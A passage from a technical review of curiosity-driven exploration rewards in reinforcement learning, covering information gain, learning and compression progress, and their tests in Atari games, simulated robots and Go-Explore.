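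Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, started from Lindley's expected gain and derived the disagreement reward from it. Their program, Plan2Explore, trains five small models to predict features of the next picture, and treats each model as one hypothesis. All five assume the same fixed amount of noise, so the second term of Lindley's formula is a constant and only H(X) matters. H(X) is large when the models' predictions are far apart, and the program uses the variance of the predictions to measure this:

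reward = Σ (prediction of model k − average prediction)² / (K − 1)

where K is the number of models and the sum runs over them.

Because the noise is assumed to be fixed, the reward measures only what the agent could learn about the average outcome. Suppose astronomers know a star's average brightness and want to learn whether it flickers slightly or strongly. The five models would all predict the same average, so the reward would be zero even though the observation would be informative. Models with similar designs and training data may also make the same wrong prediction.

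Plan2Explore also changes when the agent calculates its reward. Many earlier methods computed novelty after the agent had reached a place, so the agent learned to return to places that were no longer new. Plan2Explore estimates disagreement for imagined futures and sends the agent toward those where it expects to learn. Sekar and colleagues let their agent explore 20 simulated control problems without any task, then used the resulting world model to train the agent to stand, walk and run. It did almost as well as an agent that had received the task rewards throughout. Robotics researchers still cite this work and VIME as starting points. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a robot uses a curiosity signal from its world model to collect pictures that improve its vision.

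### Entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents

Theorists use the term "knowledge-seeking agent" for a hypothetical agent whose only goal is information and whose computing power is unlimited. Laurent Orseau defined an early version in 2011, and in 2013 he, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proposed one for environments that involve chance. Leike and Hutter compare the two in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015).

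Let ν be a candidate environment and w(ν) the agent's present probability that it is the real one. Let ν(e) be the probability of a future sequence of observations e in that environment, given the agent's planned actions. The agent's own prediction, ξ(e), is the average of ν(e) over all the candidates, weighted by w(ν). Then

value to an entropy-seeking agent = −Σ ξ(e) · log₂ ξ(e)

value to an information-seeking agent = Σ w(ν) · Σ ν(e) · log₂ [ ν(e) / ξ(e) ]

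where the sums run over sequences up to some fixed length and, in the second line, over candidates as well. The first quantity is H(X) and the second is Lindley's expected gain, both extended from one result to a sequence. If no candidate involves chance, nothing remains uncertain once the agent knows the environment, so the two values are equal. If chance plays a part, they separate. The entropy-seeking agent values a first reading of B and of C at 1 bit each, while the information-seeking agent values them at 0 and 0.531.

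The candidates in this theory are roughly all the environments a computer program could simulate, with more prior weight on those with shorter descriptions. Leike and Hutter report that both agents eventually choose as well as possible, by their own standards, in deterministic environments. The information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. A Bayesian agent that pursues an outside reward generally learns only the consequences of its own behavior.

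Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built small versions of these agents that run in a web browser and tested them in a 10-by-10 grid maze. In one experiment he placed a noise source next to the starting square. It showed random symbols from such a large set that each symbol was less probable than anything the agent expected to find elsewhere. Two kinds of entropy-seeking agent stayed and watched it, while the information-seeking agent explored the maze as usual.

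A second experiment replaced the noise with a dispenser that gave a reward at random on 75% of the steps an agent spent on its square. Aslanides ran every agent 50 times for 200 steps, with two sets of hypotheses. In one set, the agent knew there was exactly one dispenser and only had to find it. In the other, each square could independently be a wall, an empty space or a dispenser. The table gives the average share of reachable squares that each agent visited.

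| Agent | Exactly one dispenser | Squares independent |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77% | 99% |
| Entropy-seeking, reward −ξ(e) | 66% | 87% |
| Entropy-seeking, reward −log₂ ξ(e) | 66% | 73% |

The information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn after finding the only dispenser, so it then wandered at random. Its 77% result therefore doesn't show a lack of curiosity, because the unvisited squares contained no information for an agent with those hypotheses. The entropy-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser because it was the only remaining source of randomness. Aslanides attributes part of the gap between 87% and 73% to his planning program, which works poorly with a reward that grows without limit as events become less probable.

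### Planning over beliefs

The first reading of instrument C is worth 0.531 bits and the second 0.211, even though the instrument itself hasn't changed. Most reinforcement learning programs estimate a value for each state of the world, which works when the reward for reaching a state stays the same. Storck and colleagues used such a method and updated its estimates as the reward fell. To plan correctly, an agent has to treat its own belief as part of the state, so that "at instrument C, undecided" and "at instrument C, 90% confident" are different states with different values.

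Each step of an imagined future must therefore include the observation the agent might make, the belief it would then hold, and the action it would choose with that belief. Exact planning requires examining every branch. With three instruments and two possible readings from each, there are 6 branches after one step, 36 after two and about 60 million after ten. In this example many branches lead to the same belief, because the agent's belief about C depends only on how many more 1s than 0s it has seen, but in most real problems the observations can't be summarized so simply.

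Looking only one step ahead takes little computation, but it assigns no value to preparation. Walking to a laboratory or ordering a reagent may yield 0 bits and still be necessary for the experiment that yields the most. Aslanides compromised by sampling 600 imagined futures, usually six steps long. His program updated the agent's beliefs at each imagined step and restored the real ones before trying the next future. Planning took well over 99% of the computing time. For the information-seeking agent, the worst-case computing time also grew with the square of the number of hypotheses, because the program had to recalculate the entropy of the whole belief at each imagined step.

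When the hypotheses include every computable environment, the difficulty is one of principle. Leike and Hutter proved that a program can approach a nearly optimal knowledge-seeking policy by producing provisional answers that eventually settle. But there is no general way to tell when they have settled.

### A bit about dust and a bit about gravity

Suppose a shelf holds 1,000 grains of dust, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be on the left or the right half, independently of the others. A photograph of the shelf would give the agent 1,000 bits of information, while an experiment that settled which of two equally plausible laws of gravity is true would give it 1 bit. An agent that maximizes information gain per experiment would therefore choose to photograph the dust.

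Lindley's measure does not count how much else a law of gravity predicts. The first reading of C gives 0.531 bits about its setting whether the agent will use C once more or a million times. Ebrahimi and colleagues distinguish information about a parameter, such as the setting, from information about a prediction, such as a later reading. The first reading of C gives about 0.32 bits about any one later reading. An agent could calculate this separately for 100 later readings and add the results to get about 32 bits. That would reward general knowledge, but it would count the same discovery 100 times, and someone would have to decide which predictions to include. The law of gravity would score higher than the dust if the list of predictions contained more than 1,000 measurements on which the two laws disagreed and counted each grain only once.

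Another reply is to build importance into the agent's prior. If none of the agent's hypotheses concern dust, it gets no reward for the photograph. This works as long as the programmer knows in advance what to leave out. Giving important hypotheses more probability is riskier, because the same probabilities determine what the agent predicts. If the agent gives a theory one chance in a thousand, a decisive test of it has an expected information gain of only 0.011 bits. Raising the theory's probability to one half would increase that to 1 bit, but the agent would then predict as though the theory were as likely to be true as false.

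A list of target questions avoids that distortion:

value of an experiment = Σ weight of question q · expected information gain about q

where the sum runs over the questions on the list. The agent keeps its honest probabilities, and the weights express how much each answer matters. Looking ahead becomes more important, though. Suppose the only question is whether two hidden switches are in the same position, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be up or down. Seeing the first switch gives 0 bits about the question, and seeing the second then gives 1 bit. An agent that looked one step ahead would have no reason to uncover either.

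In these replies, importance still comes from outside the formula. Aslanides studies knowledge-seeking agents partly because knowledge is an objective quantity, up to a choice of hypotheses and prior. But that choice is what excludes the dust and keeps gravity. Once somebody has chosen the questions and weights, information gain is a good guide to which experiment will answer them. It can't show that the questions were worth asking, which Battleday and Gershman consider the hard part of science.

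### Hypotheses outside the model

Information gain also cannot measure the value of an idea that is missing from the agent's hypotheses. Suppose instrument C alternates, giving 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while the agent still considers only the two settings. The first reading raises its confidence in one setting to 90%, the second returns it to 50%, and this cycle repeats forever without the agent finding the pattern. Measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the agent gains 0.53 bits, then 0.74, then 0.53 again, although it began with only 1 bit of uncertainty to resolve. Under the entropy definition, the gains and losses cancel. Even then, an agent that plans by expected gain keeps reading C, because it always expects to learn something there and nothing from A or B.

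Aslanides says the only strong assumption in his setup is that the true environment is among the candidates. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same assumption and shows that a badly chosen prior can still make Bayesian agents that pursue an external reward behave very badly. Adding a hypothesis called "something else" doesn't solve the problem by itself, because Bayes' rule can't update it until someone specifies how probable it makes each reading. Including every computable environment would cover the alternating instrument, but no computer could finish the calculation. Even then, some hypotheses would be impossible to separate. For instance, no observation made before next Tuesday can distinguish the hypothesis that emeralds are green from the hypothesis that they are green until Tuesday and blue afterwards.

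A working system will have a much smaller set of hypotheses, and the experiments that matter most to science may be the ones that the set doesn't cover. Lavoisier's decision to include air in chemistry is an example. If every hypothesis concerns only solids, none gives a probability for the weight of air that a metal absorbs when heated, so the expected information gain from weighing that air is undefined.

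## Rewarding learning progress and compression progress

An agent can track its own learning without a list of hypotheses by recording its prediction errors and checking whether they are shrinking. Its learning progress is the rate at which its predictions improve. Rewarding learning progress should avoid the noisy TV problem, because predictions of pure noise never get better.

### From error to improvement

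Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, introduced this reward to repair his earlier one. Besides drawing the agent to noise, the reward for error gave it no way to tell easy material from hard and begin with the easy part. His new system added a second module, the confidence module, which learns how large the world model's error usually is. After each action both modules train on what happened, and the agent receives

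reward = expected error before training − expected error after training

He also described a version in which a separate network predicts how training will change the world model's output. Noise pushes the output up after some observations and down after others, so the expected change is close to zero, while a learnable pattern keeps pushing it in the same direction.

Schmidhuber tested the idea in a simulated world of 100 states that reacted to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent acted at random. He reported no comparison with the older reward for error, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding improvement rather than error.

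The agent can calculate the expected progress exactly for the three instruments. The table gives the expected surprisal of the next reading, in bits, and how much it falls.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reading | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fall after one reading | 0 | 0 | 0.320 |
| Further fall after a second | 0 | 0 | 0.091 |
| Total fall in the long run | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |

The agent reads C until it has almost nothing left to gain. These are averages, however, and progress on a single reading can be negative. If the second reading of C contradicts the first, the expected surprisal rises from 0.68 bits back to 1, and the agent loses 0.32 bits, much as it would under the entropy definition of information gain.

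### Estimating progress region by region

In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) wanted a reward that would work on a real robot. They worried that a robot rewarded for prediction error might keep running fast into a wall because it couldn't predict the bounce. They also criticized the 1991 formula, which compares the errors just before and just after one experience, because it is sensitive to chance and fails for a program that memorizes each example immediately.

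A simpler method compares the robot's latest errors with slightly older ones, whatever it was doing at the time. This can reward a mere change of activity. An agent that moved from instrument B to instrument A would see its surprisal fall from 1 bit to 0 and record progress, although it had learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore compare errors only within the same kind of situation. Their program, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, works as follows:

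1. The robot stores every experience, meaning what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. At first all experiences belong to one region.
2. When a region holds too many experiences, the program splits it at some value of one sensor or motor setting. It chooses the split that makes the outcomes within each part most alike.
3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors.
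4. The progress in a region is the average error in an earlier stretch of its list minus the average in the latest stretch. Each average covers about 25 predictions, and the two stretches end 15 predictions apart.
5. The robot looks at a sample of possible actions and usually takes the one whose region shows the most progress. Now and then it acts at random.

With novelty rewards, the programmer has to decide which experiences count as the same. In the second step, the program makes part of that decision by grouping experiences by their consequences, although someone still has to choose the sensors and motor settings.

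In a simulation, a curious two-wheeled robot shared a room with a toy that responded to sounds. Low sounds made the toy move at random, middle sounds made it stop, and high sounds made it jump to the robot. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. It first concentrated on the high sounds, where the distance was always close to zero, and then on the middle sounds, where the distance depended on how the robot drove. It mostly avoided the low sounds. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the middle sounds about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random. The random robot was ahead early on because the curious one was still concentrating on the high sounds.

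Oudeyer and colleagues then put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. In the run they describe in detail, it first acted at random and then spent a period just looking around. Next it tried to bite in all directions, and to bash without looking at anything in particular. It bit the first toy and bashed the second only after that. Nobody had programmed this order. They repeated the experiment 200 times in a simulation built from the real robot's recordings, and the full sequence from looking to successful biting and bashing appeared in 34% of runs. The robot reached a period of regular successful biting in every run and of successful bashing in 78%.

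The result depended on a simplified setup in which the toys returned to rest before each new action and the robot considered only the progress it expected from its next step. That version of the reward would not encourage a scientist to spend two years building an instrument before learning anything.

### Rewarding saved bits

Prediction is closely related to compression, since a program that predicts well needs to store only its mistakes. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, made compression the basis of a general theory of curiosity. The agent stores everything it has ever observed and done, and a compressor keeps looking for shorter descriptions of this history. Whenever it finds one, the agent receives

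reward = bits needed by the old compressor − bits needed by the new compressor

Both compressors have to work on the same data. Otherwise the agent could seem to improve just by moving to a place where observations are easier to compress. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) compares an agent that always sits in the dark with one that watches white noise. Neither earns a curiosity reward, because the first agent's history is already as short as it can be and the second's can't be shortened at all.

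He calls data beautiful to an observer if the observer can describe them briefly, and interesting while that description is getting shorter. Interestingness is the rate of change of compressibility:

interestingness of D to an observer = rate at which the bits the observer needs for D are falling

A familiar face can therefore be beautiful and no longer interesting.

The size of the reward now depends on how much of the history a discovery covers. An agent that takes 100 readings of C without learning the setting needs 100 bits to store them. Once it has learned the setting, it needs about 48 bits, a saving of 52. With 1,000 readings it would save about 530. This reward also avoids the dust problem that arose with information gain. A photograph of 1,000 randomly placed grains takes 1,000 bits to store both before and after the agent studies it, so the agent earns nothing. The agent does earn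 a reward for discovering a law of gravity, because the law saves bits on every fall it has recorded.

The reward can also cover ideas that nobody listed in advance. If C alternates between 1 and 0, 100 readings would take 174 bits under a model that allows only the two settings, compared with 100 bits if stored raw. A compressor that found the instruction "write 10 fifty times" might need 20 bits and would save 80. But the agent gets this reward only if the compressor can search for such instructions, because compression progress rewards a new idea once the agent has it and gives no method for finding it. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of π. A short program can compute them all, but a learner that looks only for statistical patterns will do no better than chance.

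### Newton's law, proofs and songs

Schmidhuber claims that this one drive explains essential aspects of science, mathematics and art. His strongest example is Newton's law. Suppose a physicist records the height and duration of 1,000 falls, using 10 bits for each number, or 20,000 bits in total. With the law, the physicist can calculate each duration from the height and record only the measurement error, which might take 3 bits per fall. If the law takes 200 bits to write as a program, the new description needs 10,000 + 3,000 + 200 = 13,200 bits and saves 6,800. With only 20 falls, the law would lengthen the record from 400 bits to 460, so the physicist would have no reason to adopt it. This matches the common view that a theory should explain more than it assumes.

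Saved bits are a poor measure of importance, though. Schmidhuber says that general relativity brought further progress by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions. Suppose it saved 3 bits on each of 500 astronomical measurements, or 1,500 bits. A robot whose camera records 100,000 bits a second could save more than that in two seconds by learning to store its pictures 1% more compactly. For relativity to earn the larger reward, someone would have to decide which data belong in the history, or how much each kind counts. A capable agent could also manufacture progress, for example by encrypting data and then revealing the key.

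Mathematics is harder to fit into this theory. Schmidhuber points to the beauty that mathematicians see in a short proof. But a short program can generate every theorem that follows from a set of axioms, so if only length matters, a mathematician who has the axioms has little left to compress. The theory then needs another measure he proposes, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Halving the running time then counts as much as shortening the program by one bit. Suppose a search from the axioms would reach a theorem in 2⁶⁰ steps, and a 30-bit outline of the proof would reduce this to 2¹⁰. The total would fall from 60 bits to 40 (30 for the outline and 10 for the running time), a gain of 20. A famous theorem would receive no more reward than an obscure one whose proof was equally long and equally hard to find.

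Schmidhuber's examples from art concern the listener or viewer. People don't want to hear a song they have just heard ten times, or one so strange that they can find no pattern in it. Listeners who have studied twelve-tone music tend to like Schönberg more than those who haven't. He also drew a face from a simple grid and a butterfly from arcs of circles, and reports that people who understand how the butterfly was made tend to appreciate it more. He leaves out the pleasure of a song that recalls a first kiss, which he treats as an external reward.

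These examples are suggestive, but it is hard to imagine one that would count against the theory. Nobody knows what compressor a listener uses, so one can explain almost any preference by assuming a suitable compressor. Schmidhuber proposed a proper test but did not run it in that work. People would learn to predict sequences and rate their enjoyment, to see whether it peaked when their predictions were improving fastest.

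### Why progress is hard to estimate

To maximize progress, an agent has to predict where progress will occur, and even measuring past progress is difficult. Suppose an agent already knows C's setting. Its prediction loss is then 0.15 bits for a usual reading and 3.32 bits for an odd one. The average losses over two separate sets of 25 readings will commonly differ by 0.2 or 0.3 bits by chance, which is more than twice the real progress expected from the second reading. Averaging over more readings reduces the noise, but the agent then takes longer to detect that it has stopped learning.

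*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) describes further obstacles to training a program to predict progress. The correct prediction keeps changing, because an agent that learned something from an object yesterday may learn nothing from it today. Each training example takes a lot of computation to produce, since finding out how much the agent can learn from some data may require a full training run. When a model trains on many examples together, it is hard to tell which of them improved it. In Schmidhuber's 2008 design, the compressor also works separately from the part that chooses actions, so the reward for an experiment may arrive long after the agent has moved on to something else.

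Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that information gain, learning progress and compression progress mostly measure what an agent has already learned, after it has spent the effort. When people call something interesting, they often mean that there is more to find out about it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as expected future compression progress, and ask whether past progress can predict it.

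### The shape of past progress

Herrmann and Schmidhuber's main tool is the complexity-runtime profile, a curve that shows the length of the shortest program able to produce some data within a given number of steps. For example, a program that prints the first million decimal digits of π from a stored copy is fast but about 3.3 million bits long, while one that calculates them might be only a thousand bits long but need many more steps. The curve therefore starts high and drops once there is enough time for the calculation, and each such drop is a breakthrough. To judge a new object, they join it to the agent's compressed knowledge and consider the profile of the two together, so an object also counts as interesting if it helps to compress what the agent already knew.

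The question is whether a curve seen only up to some point will drop again. For the proofs, they split each description into a model, which captures the structure in the data, and the remaining details. Let m be the size in bits of the model at the last breakthrough, and t the model size up to which the curve is known. They call t − m the stagnation length, and find that

chance of another breakthrough ≈ 2^−(t − m)

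Each further bit without a breakthrough halves the chance of a later one, and expected future progress falls in the same way. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs matter little in comparison, whereas methods such as Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity rank activities by how much recent progress each has produced.

The formula holds only up to a factor that may grow as a power of the length of the data, so the error can be large. For a million bits of data, this factor could offset 20 bits of stagnation or more, so a stagnation length of 10 bits would be nearly uninformative.

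The result also depends on which data the world is likely to contain. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors. The length prior is the probability of randomly typing the data, and the algorithmic prior is the probability of randomly typing a program that produces it. The speed prior also penalizes programs that take long to run. Suppose the best description so far is 100 bits longer than t. If another breakthrough comes, the expected saving is about 2 bits under the length prior and about 50 under the algorithmic prior. A breakthrough is also about 99 times as likely under the algorithmic prior, so the expected progress is roughly 2,500 times as large. Under the speed prior, the expected progress is close to zero because any breakthrough that needs a very long calculation is extremely improbable.

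Converting model size into running time requires the Busy Beaver function, the largest number of steps that a program of a given length can run before it stops. It grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so the running times in the proofs are mostly impossible in practice. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ran experiments on three simple systems that can, in their general form, carry out any computation. They ran every program up to a certain size for at most 100,000 steps:

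- about 120 million programs for 2-Tag systems, which repeatedly rewrite a string of letters
- about 34 million starting patterns for Rule 110, in which each cell in a row changes according to its own state and its neighbours'
- about 2.3 billion programs in Brainfuck, a programming language with only a few instructions.

When several programs gave the same output, the researchers could draw that output's real profile and see how much progress remained after each period without progress. In all three systems, less progress remained after longer periods, and more remained under the algorithmic prior than under the length prior. The speed prior gave less pessimistic estimates than in theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

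The experiments show that the pattern doesn't depend on impossible running times, but they are much simpler than real science. The Brainfuck programs had at most 11 instructions, so a description could become shorter at most ten times, and some decline was inevitable. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that richer subjects may behave differently. Living things and the weather seem to offer new regularities at every level of detail, so a long history of discoveries might be a better guide to future discoveries than the date of the last one. Herrmann and Schmidhuber have not yet found a prior that favours such subjects.

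### Decades without a breakthrough

Other things being equal, Herrmann and Schmidhuber recommend working on whatever has yielded progress most recently. Their stagnation length counts bits of model size, which increase very slowly with years of work, so a scientist who has spent thirty years on one problem without success need not take this as advice to give up. Suppose she tries every model of one size before moving on to models one bit larger, so that each bit doubles the work. If her last breakthrough came after one year and she has now worked for 32, she has covered 5 more bits, and the chance of another breakthrough is 1/32 of what it was. One more year lowers it by only about 3%. If she was right to continue last year, the passing of another year gives her little reason to stop.

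However, the rule compares problems, and a problem on which a colleague made progress last month will nearly always look better than hers. If everyone in a field followed the rule, they would all leave a stalled problem at about the same time, even if science would do better if a few people kept working on it. In a short history of his ideas, Schmidhuber writes that babies and scientists lose interest in things "predicted to remain unpredictable despite some effort". His work on the drawings suggests that the prediction matters more than the effort. He failed hundreds of times before he found a simple geometry that fitted a pretty face, so he must have expected it to exist.

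Scientists often have grounds for such an expectation that do not appear in their record of progress. Physicists began building gravitational-wave detectors in the 1960s and first detected a wave in 2015. They made no progress for about fifty years if progress is measured by signals found, but a great deal if it is measured by the sensitivity of the detectors, so an agent's verdict depends on which region it assigns the work to. General relativity also let them estimate how faint the signals would be, so they knew that a weak detector's failure to find any was no evidence that a stronger one would fail. Herrmann and Schmidhuber would treat such knowledge as a more specific prior. An agent could then rate the search as interesting throughout, but only if it already had the theory and could work out what it implied for the next detector.

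## Testing the rewards in games, simulated worlds and language-model training

The three instruments allow a simple test of any curiosity reward. A researcher trains an agent on that reward alone, lets it take 30 readings, and checks whether it has worked out C's setting. Instrument B supplies the noise. An agent that picks instruments at random, with no reward, can name the setting correctly more than 99% of the time after 30 readings. The agent rewarded for surprisal does worse, because it leaves C after one reading, and is right only 90% of the time.

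Video games allow the same test on a larger scale, because researchers can choose the score as the measure of success in advance and hide it from the agent. Most published tests use games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s.

### Curiosity without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The only reward was the agent's error in predicting features of the next picture, as in the design of Pathak and colleagues. The researchers also hid the end of each game from the agent, because the agent could learn part of the task from it. For example, in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, an agent rewarded only for staying alive would get a high score.

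The curious agent scored more points than a random one in 75% of the Atari games when it used features learned by guessing its own actions, and in 70% when it used features from a fixed random network. The study's appendix gives 71% and 67% for most of the training period. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly everywhere.

In Breakout, curiosity can lead an agent to score points. Each brick it removes makes the remaining pattern more complicated, so it keeps hitting bricks. When it runs out of lives, the wall resets to a pattern it has seen many times and can predict well, so it learns to stay alive. In Super Mario Bros., Pathak and colleagues' agent crossed just over 30% of the first level on curiosity alone. Burda and colleagues later trained theirs about 100 times as long, and a version that played 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels.

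Curiosity also does not always raise an agent's score. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximizing bounces. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that the game program malfunctioned and began cycling through background colours. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than agents that acted at random.

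Burda and colleagues tested the effect of noise in a simulated maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end. Agents trained only on that reward never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently with enough training. The researchers had not noticed this problem in the games, so they might have missed it without deliberately adding noise.

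### Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers have paid particular attention to Montezuma's Revenge because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Burda and colleagues used the game to test Random Network Distillation, which rewards an agent when its predictions fail to match the output of a fixed random network. They first trained agents without the game's score. These agents consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and in one run they found 21.

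They then added the bonus to the score and tested the learning program on six hard games. They compared it with the same program without a bonus and with a bonus for errors in predicting the next picture's features. The table gives average final scores.

| Game | No bonus | Prediction error | Random Network Distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
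| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

Random Network Distillation made a large difference in three games and little or none in the others. The low score for prediction error in Montezuma's Revenge comes from the agent that went back and forth between two rooms. Averages for this game are unreliable. When Burda and colleagues repeated one setting with ten random starting points instead of five, the result changed a good deal, probably because it depends heavily on early choices, such as whether the agent leaves the first room to the left or the right.

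The best agents rarely finished the first level, which has six doors and four keys. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut and giving up the points for opening them. The novelty bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those points. A laboratory faces a similar choice when it has to decide whether to use up a scarce sample now or keep it for a better instrument.

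### The whole Atari suite

Success in one game doesn't show that a reward is useful in general. Research groups had also often changed the learning program and the length of training along with the reward. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) held both constant. They combined one strong learning program, Rainbow, with each of four bonuses: two kinds of pseudo-count, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and Random Network Distillation. They compared these with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest but sometimes acts at random. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 1% early in training.

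In Montezuma's Revenge, agents using either pseudo-count or Random Network Distillation bonuses averaged close to 5,000 points after 200 million frames, far more than agents using ε-greedy. Random Network Distillation is the newer method but did no better than pseudo-counts, which Bellemare and colleagues had used in 2016 to reach 6,600 points in one run. Burda and colleagues reported a higher average for Random Network Distillation, but after nearly 2 billion frames.

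The advantage mostly disappeared in other games. In the six others classed as hard to explore with rare rewards, ε-greedy did about as well as the bonuses, and clearly better in Gravitar. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by a roughly equal amount in others. After 50 million frames, for example, one of the pseudo-count bonuses had nearly quadrupled the score in Seaquest, from 4,916 to 19,228, but cut it in Robotank from 62.2 to 4.6.

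Taïga and colleagues tested whether poor tuning or too little training explained the bonuses' weak results. Researchers usually tune a bonus's strength on Montezuma's Revenge, which might make it too strong for other games, so the team retuned two of the methods on five easier games. Scores improved on those five but not on other easy games. The team also extended training to 1 billion frames, but among the hard games this helped only Random Network Distillation on Montezuma's Revenge.

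They suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of the bonus's benefit. It stores past experiences and replays some more often than others, so it can learn from a rare event without having to make it happen again. If so, a curiosity reward may be most useful to a weaker learning algorithm. Noisy Networks, the only method that improved scores fairly consistently across the suite, has no curiosity reward. It adds adjustable randomness to the agent's network.

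Taïga and colleagues' result is compatible with the study of 54 environments, in which Burda and colleagues showed that curiosity can teach an agent something when it has no other reward. Taïga and colleagues tested whether curiosity adds anything for an agent that already receives the score as a reward, and found that it seldom does.

### Abandoned frontiers

A novelty reward gets used up as the agent collects it, which creates a problem that *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) calls detachment. In the paper's example, an agent starts each game between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then happens to wander into the east maze and explores all of it. The agent may never return to the unexplored half of the west maze, which is still full of reward, because the path there is now familiar and earns nothing. Its network has probably also forgotten the route, since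 learning new behaviour can overwrite old behaviour.

Ecoffet and colleagues also describe derailment, in which an agent tries to return to a promising place but its random actions throw it off course. Suppose the route needs 500 exact moves and the agent acts at random 1% of the time. If any random move ruins the attempt, it succeeds in less than 1% of attempts. Most curious agents need some random actions to discover new places, so they can't simply stop taking them.

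Go-Explore separates returning from exploring. Its designers, who include Lehman and Stanley of novelty search, have the program keep an archive of places and the routes to them. The exploration phase repeats four steps:

1. Choose a place from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those the program has seldom visited or that recently led somewhere new.
2. Go back to it without any exploration. In a simulator, the program can do this by reloading a saved state.
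3. Explore from there, for example by taking random actions.
4. Add any new places to the archive, and replace an old route when a better one turns up.

The program still needs a rule for what counts as a new place. The 2019 version shrank each picture to an 11-by-8 grid of grey squares with only a few levels of brightness, and treated pictures that became identical as the same place. Because a saved route may fail if the game behaves slightly differently, a second phase uses the best routes as demonstrations to train an agent that can handle random variation.

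Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, tested an improved version of Go-Explore on 11 games that were hard to explore or that earlier programs had played worse than people. It beat the average human score in all 11. In Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 43,791 points, about four times the previous record for programs tested under the same conditions. In Pitfall!, where earlier programs had scored nothing, it averaged 6,954.

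Their robot experiment is the better test of the explanation. A simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and it received a reward only if it succeeded. Go-Explore and an agent with a count-based curiosity reward used the same rule for what counted as a new situation. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves. The count-based agent trained for 1 billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore, but found only a fraction of the situations and never put the object on the right shelf. It received curiosity rewards for touching the object but didn't learn to grasp it reliably. Since the two methods shared a definition of novelty, the remaining explanation for the difference is how each used what it had found.

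Reloading a saved state is a large advantage, and scientists mostly can't do it in a laboratory. A chemist can repeat a published procedure or thaw a frozen sample, but she can't restore an experiment to the moment before it went wrong. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version of their method that uses learned behaviour to return to each place, which is closer to what a scientist has to do.

*Agent57* (2020), from DeepMind, kept the curiosity reward but changed how long it lasts. The agent combines a long-term measure of novelty with a memory that it clears at the start of each game. Familiar places therefore earn some reward again in every new game, which gives the agent a reason to go back through them to reach unexplored areas. It also learns a range of behaviours, from strongly exploratory to purely score-seeking, and a separate controller picks among them. Agent57 was the first program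 to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of a standard Atari set, although Ecoffet and colleagues point out that its tests involved much less randomness than theirs.

Agent57 needed an enormous amount of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives its score in the game Alien as about 3,100 after 1 billion frames and about 253,000 after 90 billion, which is more than 47 years of continuous play. In Asterix, Agent57 scored about 2,800 after 1 billion frames, while the paper's new agent scored about 862,000 after 200 million. Since changes to an agent can make that much difference, a high score is weak evidence of how much the curiosity reward contributed.

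### Who put the rewards there

Curiosity rewards work well in games partly because people designed the games. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers are good at leading players through a series of new experiences, so game scores often rise along with a reward for seeking novelty. A new room usually means progress, and a player who fails usually returns to a beginning he has already seen. An agent that simply avoids familiar screens will often be doing what the designer wanted.

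Novelty is a less reliable guide in science than in games designed to reward exploration. A chemist can make endless new compounds by adding one more carbon atom to a chain, and most of them will not teach her anything important, while a failed experiment may be her most informative result of the year. A wrong move in a game also wastes only a fraction of a second. Games provide good evidence that a reward can drive exploration, and they can expose a bad reward, as the noisy-television experiment did. But they provide only weak evidence that a reward leading an agent to hidden rooms will also lead it to good scientific questions.

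### Six rewards and three goals

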